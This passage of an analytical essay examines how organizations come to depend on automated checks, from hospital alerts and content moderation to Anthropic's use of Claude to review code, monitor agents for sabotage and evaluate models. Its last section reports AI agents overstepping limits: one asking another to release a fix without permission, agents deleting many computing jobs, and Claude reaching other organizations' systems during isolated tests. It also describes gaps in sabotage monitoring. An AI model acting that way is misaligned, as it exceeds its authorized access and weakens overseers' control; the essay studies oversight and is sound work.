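| Filter gets worse and passes 4 of 9 | 14 | 29% | 4 |

The filter is a large improvement, and even after it gets worse, the team finds more than it did when it was struggling with the full list. But the AI is now the only reader of about 90 of every 108 alerts. When it starts closing real ones, the only change the analysts see is slightly fewer alerts.

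Nobody has to decide to stop reading those alerts, because the team was already leaving most of them unread. If a manager then cuts the team to match the shorter queue, as in the earlier code review example, the organization comes to depend on the filter. When the filter fails and all 108 alerts come back, the smaller team can read only 18 of them and will find one or two real problems, slightly fewer than the tired team found before.

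Training an AI on past decisions adds another risk. If tired analysts closed real alerts without reading them, the records label those alerts as harmless. An AI that imitates the analysts will close similar alerts, and a test against the same records will count those closures as correct. Hospitals could have the same problem. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) includes among its proposed remedies for alert fatigue software that learns how each doctor responds to alerts and suppresses some accordingly. Such software might hide kidney warnings from a doctor who had stopped reading them.

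None of these studies follows one organization from alert fatigue to adopting an AI filter to depending on it. The Metro case comes closest, with ignored alarms, automatic deletion and then a second tool, but the authority failed to use that second tool reliably.

### When fewer alerts help

An organization can respond to alert fatigue by removing useless alerts, so that the rest are worth reading, instead of adding a filter. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) describes an academic medical center whose new system produced 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The center withdrew the system and redesigned it with stricter criteria, which cut alerts by 75%, and staff accepted more of those that remained. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital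 retired irrelevant alerts.

These results are hard to interpret because removing ignored alerts lowers the override rate by itself. Suppose pharmacists accept 70 alerts out of 1,000, and the hospital then retires 500 that they always ignored. The override rate falls from 93% to 86% even if they treat every remaining alert as before. To show that people had become more attentive, a hospital would need to compare their responses to the same kinds of alert before and after the change.

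Results are more encouraging for tiered systems, in which only the more serious alerts interrupt the doctor. Clinicians accepted 67% of the interruptive alerts in a 2006 study by Shah and colleagues, described in Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*. That is far above the usual rate, although the hospitals had also chosen the alerts more carefully than most commercial systems do. People apparently still respond to alarms when most are worth the interruption.

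The way an organization cuts its alerts also matters. Wong, Currey and colleagues simulated silencing the sepsis model for eight hours after each alert, which greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of those left were still false. When a hospital retires a type of alert, a committee can record which one and why, and doctors know that the computer no longer warns them about it. An AI that judges alerts one at a time leaves no such list, so somebody has to keep reading a sample of the alerts it closes. In the example, reading a tenth of them means about nine extra alerts for every 1,000 cases. With the filter working well, the reader would find a wrongly closed alert about once in every 10,000 cases. If the filter slipped to passing only 4 of the 9 alerts it should pass, she would find one about every 2,000 cases.

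## What happened when automated tools stopped or took over: content moderation, accounting and colonoscopy

A team can learn how often its AI filter is wrong by sampling the alerts the filter closes, but this doesn't show what its members could still do if the filter stopped. To measure that, someone would have to count what people catch while the filter is unavailable.

A full test of dependence needs counts of what people caught before the tool arrived, what people and the tool catch together, and what people catch once the tool is gone. The earlier example of 10,000 code changes included all three. Real organizations seldom have them all, often because nobody thought to measure what people caught on their own before the tool was bought.

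### Wikipedia without ClueBot NG

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, so some people vandalize it and others undo, or "revert", the damage. ClueBot NG, which began work on the English edition in late 2010, looks for vandalism among new edits and reverts it without human approval. In the first half of 2011 the bot went down four times, for days to weeks each time. Wikipedia keeps a public record of every edit, so researchers could see who reverted what during the outages. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, treated the outages as natural experiments.

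Geiger and Halfaker compared reverts by bots, by people working unaided and by people using software that helps them find and undo bad edits. The Signpost's *Recent research* (2013), a review in Wikipedia's own newspaper, reports that the vast majority of bot reverts came within a minute of the edit. No other tool made those quick reverts while ClueBot NG was down, and the median time to revert nearly doubled. Editors at first reverted a significantly smaller share of the edits made during an outage, but Geiger and Halfaker found that they eventually reverted the bad edits they had missed.

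When the median time to remove vandalism doubles, some delays can grow by much more. Suppose the bot normally removes a third of all vandalism within a minute, and those edits stay up for an hour when the bot is down. Everyone who opens the pages during that hour sees the vandalism, even if the typical bad edit stays up only a few minutes longer.

The study compared the outages with periods when ClueBot NG was running, not with the time before it existed, so it shows how much Wikipedia relied on the bot but not whether Wikipedia had come to depend on it. ClueBot NG was only a few months old, but editors were already used to having a bot because a simpler predecessor had been reverting vandalism since 2007.

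Wikipedia also had advantages that a company might lack. Nobody had cut the number of volunteers to account for the bot's work, and the people who stepped in still had their other tools. Vandalism is also easy to spot on a public page, whereas a bug in a payment system may go unnoticed for months. The amount of vandalism presumably stayed about the same during the outages, but it might not have if AI agents had been making the bad edits.

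ClueBot NG had formal approval. On English Wikipedia, a Bot Approvals Group regulates which bots may edit and in what ways, and *ORES* (2019), a paper on Wikipedia's machine learning service, notes that the group can shut down a bot that acts against the community's consensus. Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG* page links to the bot's approval and gives administrators an emergency switch. The approval covers what the bot may do, but not how many people should keep looking for vandalism themselves.

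Communities can also change how much they rely on a bot after seeing it work. A volunteer on Spanish Wikipedia built PatruBOT, which reverted every edit that a classifier scored above a set threshold for likely damage. In 2018 SeroBOT replaced it, using a higher threshold that left more of the doubtful edits to people.

### YouTube with fewer reviewers

YouTube lost much of its human review in 2020, when the pandemic sent reviewers home. Normally its software flags videos and people decide whether to remove them. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) reports that reviewers clear millions of flagged videos each quarter. With fewer reviewers, the company could have limited removals to what they could handle, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos up. It chose instead to let the software remove many videos that no person had reviewed, and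 said openly that some of them would be harmless. It accepted more errors of this kind for violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled.

Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* gives the number of removals before and after the switch, and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives the number of appeals. The remaining figures come from YouTube or are calculated from these figures.

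| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Appeals per 100 removals | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated | About 40,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstated per 100 removals | 0.7 | 1.4 |

The 11.4 million removals were about 1.9 times the previous quarter's 6.1 million, though YouTube described them as more than double. The Hungarian government's *YouTube set a record in the second quarter of 2020* (2020) reports that YouTube removed about 9 million videos in the same quarter of 2019, so the rise over a year was only about 27%. The quarterly jump looks bigger because removals were low in the first quarter of 2020.

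People appealed about the same share of removals as before, but their appeals succeeded twice as often. That is good evidence that the reviewers had been preventing mistakes, though it doesn't show how many. The owners of about 97% of the removed videos never appealed, and they had less reason to because YouTube mostly stopped issuing strikes, its penalties against a channel, for videos that no person had reviewed. If a million of the 11.4 million removals were mistakes, about 84% of those mistakes were not reversed. The figures also leave out harmful videos that the software missed.

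Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that software first detected 95% of the removed videos. A classifier that flagged far too many videos would score just as well, so this figure doesn't measure the software's quality.

Search Engine Journal's *YouTube removed twice as many videos after switch to AI moderation* reports that by September 2020 YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, had told the *Financial Times* that people were again vetting potentially harmful videos. YouTube's statement described a partial return, with reviewers going first to the areas where they would have the most impact. The company could reverse course within months because it still had reviewers to call back.

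### Reddit's AutoModerator and the people who write its rules

On Reddit, volunteers moderate each community, or subreddit. Many use AutoModerator, a program that checks new posts and comments against rules the moderators write. A moderator named Chad Birch built it, and Reddit adopted it across the site in 2015. It doesn't use AI, and in principle anyone on a moderation team can read the rules to see exactly what it will do.

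For *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019), Jhaver, Birman and colleagues worked as Reddit moderators for over a year and interviewed 16 others. The subreddits they studied included r/politics and r/space, each with millions of subscribers (MIT Technology Review, *Reddit's automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect*, 2019). According to Frantz's summary of the paper (2020), some teams leave the bots to a few members because the others find them too technical or have no interest in learning, and this has sometimes gone badly.

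The rules also tend to grow. Moderators add the misspellings people use to get banned words past the filter, and they often add conditions to narrow rules that remove innocent posts. Each edit makes sense, but after a few years the team has a long file of keywords and search patterns that only its writers can follow. Song, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *ModSandbox*, interviewed five moderators who wrote such rules. Two of them, including one who considered himself an expert, had trouble working out which part of a post had triggered which rule. The team then depends on the rule writer as well as the software. If she leaves, the rules keep running, but the other moderators may be afraid to change them.

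Moderators also have no good way to predict what a new rule will do. Two of the five tested their rules by submitting made-up posts from fake accounts. Song and colleagues built a tool that, much like shadow mode, runs a draft rule on a community's existing posts and points out likely mistakes. Ten moderators who tried it wrote more precise rules.

Reddit's AutoModerator removed 103.6 million posts and comments in 2021, or 58.9% of all moderator removals. In a later report, Reddit said 68.6% of moderator removals were automated, though that figure also counts newer moderation apps. Robert Peck, who moderated two large picture forums, told MIT Technology Review that he would "be lost" without AutoModerator.

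Still, *The effects of machine powered content moderation* (2022), which covers 156 subreddits, reports that moderators did 20.2% more corrective activity and 14.9% more supportive activity with members after they delegated work to machines. As with Xu and colleagues' result on Copilot's code reviewer, the software may not have caused the increase, because people may have turned to it when their communities were getting busier. But the result is also consistent with moderators spending the time they saved on work that needs a person, which is the purpose of the tool.

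In August 2026 Reddit announced that newer tools would eventually replace AutoModerator's enforcement functions. The main one, Rules Hub, uses language models to judge whether a post breaks the intent of a rule written in plain English. The Next Web's *Reddit's new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) reports that Reddit had tested it in over 700 communities and promised not to change existing enforcement until the replacements were proven. Moderators choose whether Rules Hub flags a suspected violation for review or removes it automatically, according to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026). That choice could serve as an approval point if the team discusses and records it.

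With Rules Hub, every moderator will be able to read the rules. Moderators may find it harder to predict how the model will apply them, because a rule against "low-effort posts" contains no keyword to look up. An updated model could also start applying the same rule differently, and the team would have no edit to notice because the rule's text would not have changed.

### How a classifier shapes the evidence about itself

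Moderators mostly learn about AutoModerator's mistakes from reports and complaints. If it misses an abusive comment, members see the comment and can report it to the moderation queue. If it removes an innocent post outright, almost nobody sees the post, though the author can complain or a moderator can search the log. One moderator told Song and colleagues that he wouldn't see such posts "unless I go searching", which he didn't do often.

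Moderators can instead set a rule to hold posts in the queue for review. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025) surveyed 110 moderators for *Think about it like you're a firefighter* and describe the queue as the only place on Reddit where moderators can systematically check what AutoModerator has filtered. Some moderators clear it daily like a checklist and others use it to look for patterns across the community, but the software has already chosen much of what both groups see.

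On a large platform, this selection can make a classifier look much better than it is. Suppose 10,000 of a million posts break the rules. A classifier sends 12,000 posts to reviewers, and 8,000 of those are violations. Users report 500 of the 2,000 it missed. The company now knows of 8,500 violations, and the classifier found 8,000 of them, so its recall appears to be 94% when it is actually 80%.

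Then the classifier gets worse and finds only 6,000. If users have grown tired of reporting and report only a tenth of the violations it misses, the company knows of 6,400 violations and apparent recall is still 94%, though true recall has fallen to 60%. A manager would see fewer violations and the same recall, and could reasonably think users were behaving better.

Reviewing a random sample of the posts the classifier didn't flag would expose the problem. Reviewers would find about 20 violations in 10,000 such posts before the decline and about 40 after it. The work is dull because nearly every post is harmless, and a company that wants to save on reviewers may see it as the obvious thing to cut.

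Outsiders can also test moderation tools by submitting their own posts. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) audited AutoMod, a set of machine learning filters on the streaming site Twitch, by sending messages to streams that only the researchers could see. AutoMod missed up to 94% of the hateful messages in some test collections. It also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless messages that used sensitive words to teach or empower people. It seemed to rely mainly on slurs to identify hate. Messages from a research collection may differ from what Twitch users write, but the researchers knew which ones were hateful without relying on AutoMod.

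Reviewers' decisions also train the next version of many classifiers, as YouTube says of its own. If reviewers see only what the current version flags, the next version gets few examples of what the current one misses.

### Automation in Europe, and changes at Meta and TikTok

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to report their moderation decisions to a public database. For each decision, they state whether software detected the post and whether the decision was fully, partly or not at all automated. Chiara Drolsbach and Nicolas Pröllochs analyzed 156 million of these statements from two months in late 2023. Software detected and decided on most of the rule-breaking content, but X reported using no automation. Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci examined 353 million statements from the database's first 100 days and found more inconsistencies in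 X's statements than in any other platform's. The share of decisions reported as automated therefore depends partly on how each company fills in the form.

The share of removals made by software can be accurate and still mislead, because it rises when people remove fewer posts. In August 2025 TikTok put hundreds of British moderation jobs at risk and said that automation identified and removed over 85% of the posts it took down for breaking its rules. Suppose software removes 85 posts for every 15 that people remove. If the company halves its human moderation and people remove only 7.5, the automated share rises to 92%, although the software hasn't improved and the platform removes fewer posts overall. If the company then cites the new figure to justify further cuts, the share will keep rising.

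TikTok confirmed these cuts publicly and described them as a reorganization that would concentrate the work in fewer places and make more use of AI. It had already planned to close a moderation team of about 150 people in Berlin, whose staff went on strike over the plan in July 2025. In each case, the company made a decision and the workers knew about it. The public announcements didn't identify any tests showing that software and moderators elsewhere would catch what these teams had caught.

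Meta partly switched off its automated moderation tools in January 2025 because it had concluded that they were removing too many harmless posts. It announced that automated scanning would focus on illegal and severe violations, and that it would usually act on lesser ones only after someone reported a post.

Meta's reduction in automated scanning comes closer to a proper withdrawal test than most changes in moderation, because Meta estimates how common violations are from a sample of what people view, whether or not a classifier flagged it. In the first quarter of 2025, the company reported about half as many enforcement mistakes in the United States as in the previous quarter. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% of views on Facebook to about 0.09%, an increase of roughly 30% to 50%. Bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike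 in March. Both kinds of content remained rare. Meta also changed some of its rules in January 2025, so the effect of the reduced scanning is hard to isolate.

Meta also announced its March 2026 shift toward AI enforcement, described earlier. Other changes came with less explanation. In spring 2025 a contractor in Barcelona that moderated posts for Meta moved to cut about 2,000 jobs after losing the work. Ending the contract was also Meta's decision, but it was not a public decision to have software take over the checking.

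### An accounting firm that lost its software

Moderators make thousands of similar decisions a day, which a company can count, but it is harder to measure how well accountants understand their own books. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied what happened to that understanding at one firm.

The firm used a program to account for fixed assets such as buildings and machines. The program calculated how to spread the cost of each asset over the years it was in use, and made the resulting entries. It worked for years without much trouble. When the firm stopped using it, the accountants, who had been responsible for the results throughout, found that they no longer understood this part of their work well enough to do it themselves.

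Rinta-Kahila and colleagues used interviews at the firm to build a model of how this happened. As people relied more on the program, they paid less attention to what it was doing, made less effort to maintain their own knowledge, and checked its results less carefully. They lost skill as a result, which made them more reliant on the program. Managers became complacent too, and neither they nor the accountants necessarily noticed the loss, because the work was still correct.

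The firm had chosen to buy the program and later to withdraw it. Its staff lost expertise between those decisions, and nobody seems to have considered whether the firm could do without it. The firm still needed people who could judge whether the results were right. Letting a skill go can be sensible when people rarely need it; few accountants, for example, need to do long division by hand.

The case shows how dependence can develop over years in a real workplace, which the laboratory experiments couldn't show. But its evidence is largely people's recollections, and it includes no count of errors before, during and after the program's use. Some accountants who understood fixed assets may simply have left. The program's replacement also caused difficulties that even an expert would have had to work through. The accountants rebuilt their knowledge, but had to do so while work was waiting.

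The program did the accounting as well, so it wasn't purely an oversight tool. That makes the case more relevant to AI-written code, where programmers may be responsible for changes they neither wrote nor read closely.

### Colonoscopies without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer, and removes them. AI tools now analyze the live video and mark possible growths on the screen. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

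Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) used records from four Polish centers that introduced such a tool around the end of 2021 as part of a trial. Afterward, the examination date determined whether doctors used the AI, so they still did some colonoscopies without it. The study compared these unassisted colonoscopies with those from the three months before the AI was introduced. The 19 doctors in the study had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

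| Colonoscopies | Number | Patients with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate was 6 percentage points lower than before, with a statistical uncertainty range of about 1.6 to 10.5 points. If the AI caused the whole drop, the same doctors missed an adenoma they would once have found in about one in 17 patients examined without it.

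This is the only study in this section with all the measurements needed to test for dependence, and its results, taken at face value, show dependence. But doctors using the AI also found adenomas in fewer patients than they had before it was introduced. Detection rates with and without the AI would both fall if later patients had fewer adenomas. Both could also fall if doctors searched less carefully, because the software can mark only what the doctor brings into view.

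Critics suggested another explanation, that the doctors may have been tired or hurried. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies in the data rose from 795 before the AI arrived to 1,382 afterward. If the same doctors did them all, they were doing about 70% more examinations. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex, but an observational study can't adjust for everything that changed at a clinic that winter.

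The study's term, "deskilling", may also be too strong. Three months seems a short time for a doctor with thousands of colonoscopies behind her to lose the ability to recognize an adenoma, but it is long enough for her to get used to waiting for the software's mark. People in the 1993 flight simulator experiment changed how they monitored within about 20 minutes. Such a habit might disappear after a week without the AI, while lost skill would take retraining. The study can't distinguish the two, because the doctors kept alternating between examinations with and without AI.

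### What else changed, and how fast people recovered

| Case | What went away | Main comparison | What else may have changed | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClueBot NG | The tool, four times | Periods with the bot running | Little that is known, and the outages repeated | Other editors took over at once, but more slowly |
| YouTube | Much of the human review | The previous quarter | The pandemic, and how readily software removed videos | Reviewers began returning within months |
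| Meta, 2025 | Some automated scanning | The previous quarter | Some of the rules | Meta meant the change to last |
| Accounting firm | The software | People's recollections | Staff and the replacement system | Slow, by relearning on the job |
| Colonoscopy | The AI, on some days | The three months before the AI | Workload and perhaps the patients | Not measured |

The ClueBot NG case provides the clearest evidence of cause. The bot failed four times, and something else is unlikely to have slowed Wikipedia's editors during each outage and then stopped. The accounting case provides the weakest evidence of cause but covers the longest exposure to automation. Recovery was quickest where people had kept doing the work in some form, as Wikipedia's editors had, and slowest at the accounting firm, where they had stopped. This pattern is only suggestive because the cases differ in so many other ways,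 but it is what Bainbridge would have predicted.

Recovery seems to have depended less on how an organization had decided to rely on a tool than on whether people stayed in practice. But YouTube said which check it was giving up and when, which made its errors easier to study. At the accounting firm, the first clear sign that staff had lost skills came after the software was gone.

The planted-fault tests suggested earlier could use part of the Polish design. A company could turn its AI reviewer off on randomly chosen days and compare what people catch with and without it, while workload and staff stay roughly the same.

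## AI developers' own records of AI supervising AI

An AI reviewer is harder to switch off, even for a one-day test, at a company where AI also writes most of the code. Clinton reports in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that by August 2026, Claude models were writing about 80% of the code Anthropic merged. Other Claude models review that code and monitor the agents that write it. Anthropic has published enough for outsiders to follow, almost month by month, how people's role in this work shrank. But the company chose what to publish, and it seldom reports how often the tools were wrong.

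### From comments to approvals

In February, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, might tamper with Anthropic's own systems or research. The safeguards it listed included human review of code before it entered the company's shared codebases. A Claude model also checked the code for common errors, obvious security flaws and changes that did not match their descriptions.

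When Anthropic released its code reviewer to customers on March 9, the tool already commented on nearly every pull request inside the company, and people still gave every approval. The share of pull requests with substantive review comments had risen from 16% to 54%. The tool once flagged a one-line change that would have broken a live service's login system, and the engineer said they wouldn't have caught it. Given that low starting share, human review seems to have been fairly thin before the tool arrived, although some reviewers must have read changes closely and found nothing to say.

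By July, the team that makes Claude Code had stopped requiring human review for some code changes. Cat Wu, a member of the team, described the process, which took more than six months, in the interview *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). At first, people reviewed every change. The team then identified files in which the AI reviewer was catching "100% of the issues" and dropped human review for those files. Named owners still read every change to the most critical parts. After an incident, the team added the faulty change to a test set that later versions of the reviewer had to pass.

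In August, Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, described a similar policy for the whole company. Anthropic was "reserving human review for regulated or truly critical code". Every change in some codebases still required human approval, but elsewhere AI reviewers could approve changes. The company logged each automated approval and the reasoning behind it, and people checked a sample weighted toward riskier changes.

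*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026), published in October, describes a classifier that reads each change and determines whether no person, one person or two people must approve it, though some parts of the code always need a person. The team wants most changes to merge with at most one person involved, without any rise in reverts or incidents. That person can be the author, so a change can meet the goal even if the only person who reads it is the engineer who asked Claude to write it.

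People also do less of the work that follows a review. In late November, Osmani (2026) wrote in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* that an agent on the team commonly handles reviewers' comments, so the code has often changed once before the author gets back to it. The same week, Anthropic released a test version of Claude Ship, a set of agents that review pull requests for customers (Smith, 2026, *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*).

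One part of Claude Ship could give customers a clear approval point. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a policy file that sets how many people must approve a change to each part of the code and where Claude may approve changes. Each rule can include a note of its purpose, and a team can first run the policy in "observe mode", which works like shadow mode. But anyone who can merge the file can turn the system on, even without the authority to give up a human check. According to the manual, a rule allowing Claude to approve changes doesn't start an AI review by itself. Claude can then approve a change that neither a person nor an AI reviewer has examined, so a team might record its decision properly and still misunderstand what it has agreed to.

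### How deliberate the decisions were

Clinton writes that Anthropic makes "deliberate decisions on what parts to automate", and the record mostly supports this. Staff removed human review in steps, ran tests before each step and described the process publicly. But at the software company that He and colleagues studied, human review shrank mostly without such decisions.

It is less clear how much Anthropic's tests could reveal. Clinton says every new AI reviewer starts in shadow mode, in which its comments go to people for approval "until trust is earned". People who judge these comments learn how often they are right, but not what the tool missed, unless they also search the code themselves. The March announcement likewise reports that engineers marked less than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect, but gives no figure for missed bugs. Clinton's team also tries to get malicious changes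 past new reviewers, which measures misses, at least for that kind of change.

Wu's "100% of the issues" can include only issues that somebody found. If the people reviewing those files began with the AI's comments, they may have searched less widely, as the developers in Tufano's experiment did. The tool would then seem perfect partly because people had stopped finding what it missed. The team studies its incidents, which would expose some of those bugs, but many bugs never cause an incident.

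According to Clinton, the new automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's chat service. This is good evidence for adding the checks, because the earlier ones had missed all those bugs, but it is weaker evidence for removing human reviewers. Bugs that human reviewers caught never reached the service, so they weren't included in the test, and the test doesn't show whether AI would have caught them too.

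The best evidence that the policy works is the team's revert rate. From June to September, merged changes to Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. If changes had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would have risen by 20%, for example from 50 in 1,000 changes to 60 in 2,000. The revert rate may miss some faults, because the team releases new features behind switches and can quickly turn a faulty one off instead of reverting the change. The team also tracks incidents, but Wang gives no figures for them.

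Anthropic automated its security review of new projects in a similar way. At first, Claude read project designs and pointed out possible weaknesses, saving the security team most of its time. Once the team trusted Claude's judgment of risk, it let other teams approve their own projects whenever Claude rated a launch as low-risk. A tool that had started as an aid to security reviewers now determined whether they saw a project at all, and this was a deliberate decision. Clinton doesn't mention how many projects Claude wrongly rated as low-risk, which readers would need to know to judge whether the decision was a good one.

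Even deliberate decisions can leave other people with outdated beliefs. The February report relied on human code review as one protection against sabotage, but by August that protection no longer applied to much of the company's code. Wu gave no dates for the individual steps, so it isn't clear when the February description stopped being accurate. Anyone who relied on that description through the summer would have been like the units in Snook's account, which planned around rules that other units no longer followed. The company returned to the subject in its next risk assessment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August, which has a separate section on pull request reviews.

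Going back to human review would now be very hard. Wang reports that the number of changes entering Anthropic's main codebase rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 a day in September. At ten minutes each, reading them all would have taken about 52 full-time reviewers in May and 625 in September. Without its AI reviewers, the company would have to slow down drastically or merge most of its code unread. The people who took over would also know too little about the code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody has a complete picture of the codebase in mind.

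Anthropic has an agent that diagnoses faults but has no permission to release fixes. After a model upgrade, it asked another agent to release one without being told to, and a human reviewer stopped the change. The agent's role had shifted because the underlying model improved, although its assigned job was the same. The company noticed because a person still reviewed changes at that stage. Clinton also argues that narrowly focused AI reviewers don't share blind spots, but paddo (2026) objects in *Claude Reviewing Claude* that they are all Claude.

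### A classifier in place of the permission click

Before auto mode, users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. That rate alone doesn't prove that they had stopped reading the requests, but the *Sabotage Risk Report* separately judged that Anthropic employees were weak at reviewing commands. It suggested that the employees had become less cautious because almost none of the commands they reviewed were malicious. Wolfe and colleagues found the same effect in people who searched pictures for rare targets.

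Anthropic built auto mode in response to this fatigue. It tested auto mode's classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had attempted a dangerous action its user hadn't authorized. The fast first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones. Adding the slower second stage reduced wrongful blocks to 0.4% but increased missed dangerous actions to 17%, or about 9 of the 52.

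The test had only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It also included only actions that somebody noticed, either because an employee refused them or because a later check flagged them. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed may be harder for a classifier to catch. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

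Anthropic compares the classifier's 17% miss rate with two kinds of user. Auto mode is a large improvement for someone who had turned off permission requests, but the company calls it "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reads every request. Anthropic built auto mode because of users in between, who still clicked "approve" but had stopped paying close attention. The classifier does better than these users if they catch fewer than 83% of dangerous actions. They very likely do, but Anthropic's post includes no measurement of what users caught.

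That missing number became more important in August, when Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans. According to the original post, auto mode was meant mainly for people who were already skipping permission requests. The default also applied to people who read those requests carefully and had never chosen a setting. For them, the switch may have been the regression Anthropic described, unless the classifier had improved enough by then.

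People seem to quickly forget reviewing permission requests themselves. Wu told Willison that when Claude Code was new, she read every request "extremely carefully". Her colleague Thariq Shihipar said it now felt as if auto mode had always existed, and added, "I don't even remember pressing yes and allow." He was speaking lightly, but he works on the product, so he had more reason than most users to know when it changed. If Anthropic had to withdraw the classifier, many users would return to a task they barely remember and had done badly.

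### Ten thousand flags and twenty transcripts

Auto mode stops some actions before they run. Anthropic also has Claude models check employees' agent sessions afterward for signs of sabotage or other misbehavior. The *Sabotage Risk Report* describes how this worked in February. For more than 90% of employees, a monitor examined at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Claude Code produced. A series of steps then reduced the monitor's flags to few enough for one person to read.

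| Step | Who or what did it | Weekly amount | Test results in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag suspicious actions | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 10,000 flags | Caught 91% to 100% of planted cases |
| Remove common false alarms | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not given | None |
| Summarize what remained | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not given | None |
| Read the results | A researcher | The summaries and about 20 full transcripts | None |

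The monitor covered more than 10% of actions, because each time it ran, it read the whole session up to that point. If it ran on a random tenth of actions, it would have about an 89% chance of reading a harmful command that was followed by 20 more actions.

Suppose that 10 of the 10,000 weekly flags were serious. A researcher who picked 20 flags at random each week would find a serious one about once a year. Finding them more often depended on the filter keeping the serious flags and the summaries describing them accurately. Anthropic tested the monitor on 187 artificial cases of subtle sabotage, where it caught 91%, and on three smaller sets, where it caught a higher share. Anthropic reported that it had not evaluated the filter. If the filter had wrongly removed half of the serious flags, only about 46% of the sabotage that the monitor examined would have reached the summaries, but the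 published recall would still have been 91%.

This differs from the usual informal reliance. Nobody had been reading 10,000 flags a week before the AI started, so the monitor added a check, and Anthropic disclosed that the filter was untested. But readers of the conclusions may forget about the filter. According to the report, neither the monitor nor employees had found any action in real use that would contribute significantly to serious sabotage. How reassuring that finding is depends partly on what the filter removed.

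The company could have found out by having one person read a random 200 of the flags that the filter removed. At ten minutes per flag, that would have taken most of a week, while reading all 10,000 flags would have taken about 42 full-time people.

The August report covers the period up to mid-July. According to a security blog's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had by then switched to two monitors running on newer models. They examined all traffic in one common category of agent use but only a small sample in some others. People read about 50 sessions a week, two and a half times as many as in February. The work they oversaw almost certainly grew faster, given that daily changes to the main codebase rose twelvefold between May and September.

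METR, an outside organization that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, had an employee spend three weeks in February and March looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring. The employee found several that Anthropic hadn't known about, and Anthropic has since fixed some of them. METR (2026) also reviewed an unredacted copy of the February sabotage report.

In the clearest failure, the monitors didn't cover one employee's agents, which deleted a large number of computing jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record that could confirm this. At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced that the company had extended this kind of monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents.

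### When Claude evaluates Claude

Anthropic also uses its models to test new models before release. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which it published with the model, the company wrote that evaluation "increasingly relies on our models". The wording suggests that the reliance grew gradually and that the company noticed it along the way, but not that anyone chose a level of reliance in advance.

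According to the *Sabotage Risk Report*, older Claude models ran or scored several of the tests of whether Opus 4.6 might have dangerous goals. Anthropic trusted them mainly because people had spent "dozens of hours" reviewing their output, and also because Opus 4.5 had behaved as expected in ordinary use. Anthropic also asked Opus 4.5 to rate how much each of Opus 4.6's training tasks might encourage a model to seek power. No rated task scored above 18 out of 100, but the rating failed to run on a small minority of tasks.

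Dozens of hours of reading is evidence, and many organizations that use AI reviewers probably have less. But the report gives no figure for how often the people disagreed with the models. Without an error rate, it is hard to tell whether a later model does the job better or worse. The review also has to be repeated as the evaluators and the models under test change.

In July, Anthropic searched for cases in which Claude had reached the real internet during security tests that were supposed to be isolated. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. But the agent had missed a set of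 transcripts that contained a fourth case. Staff noticed the set in August while gathering files for METR.

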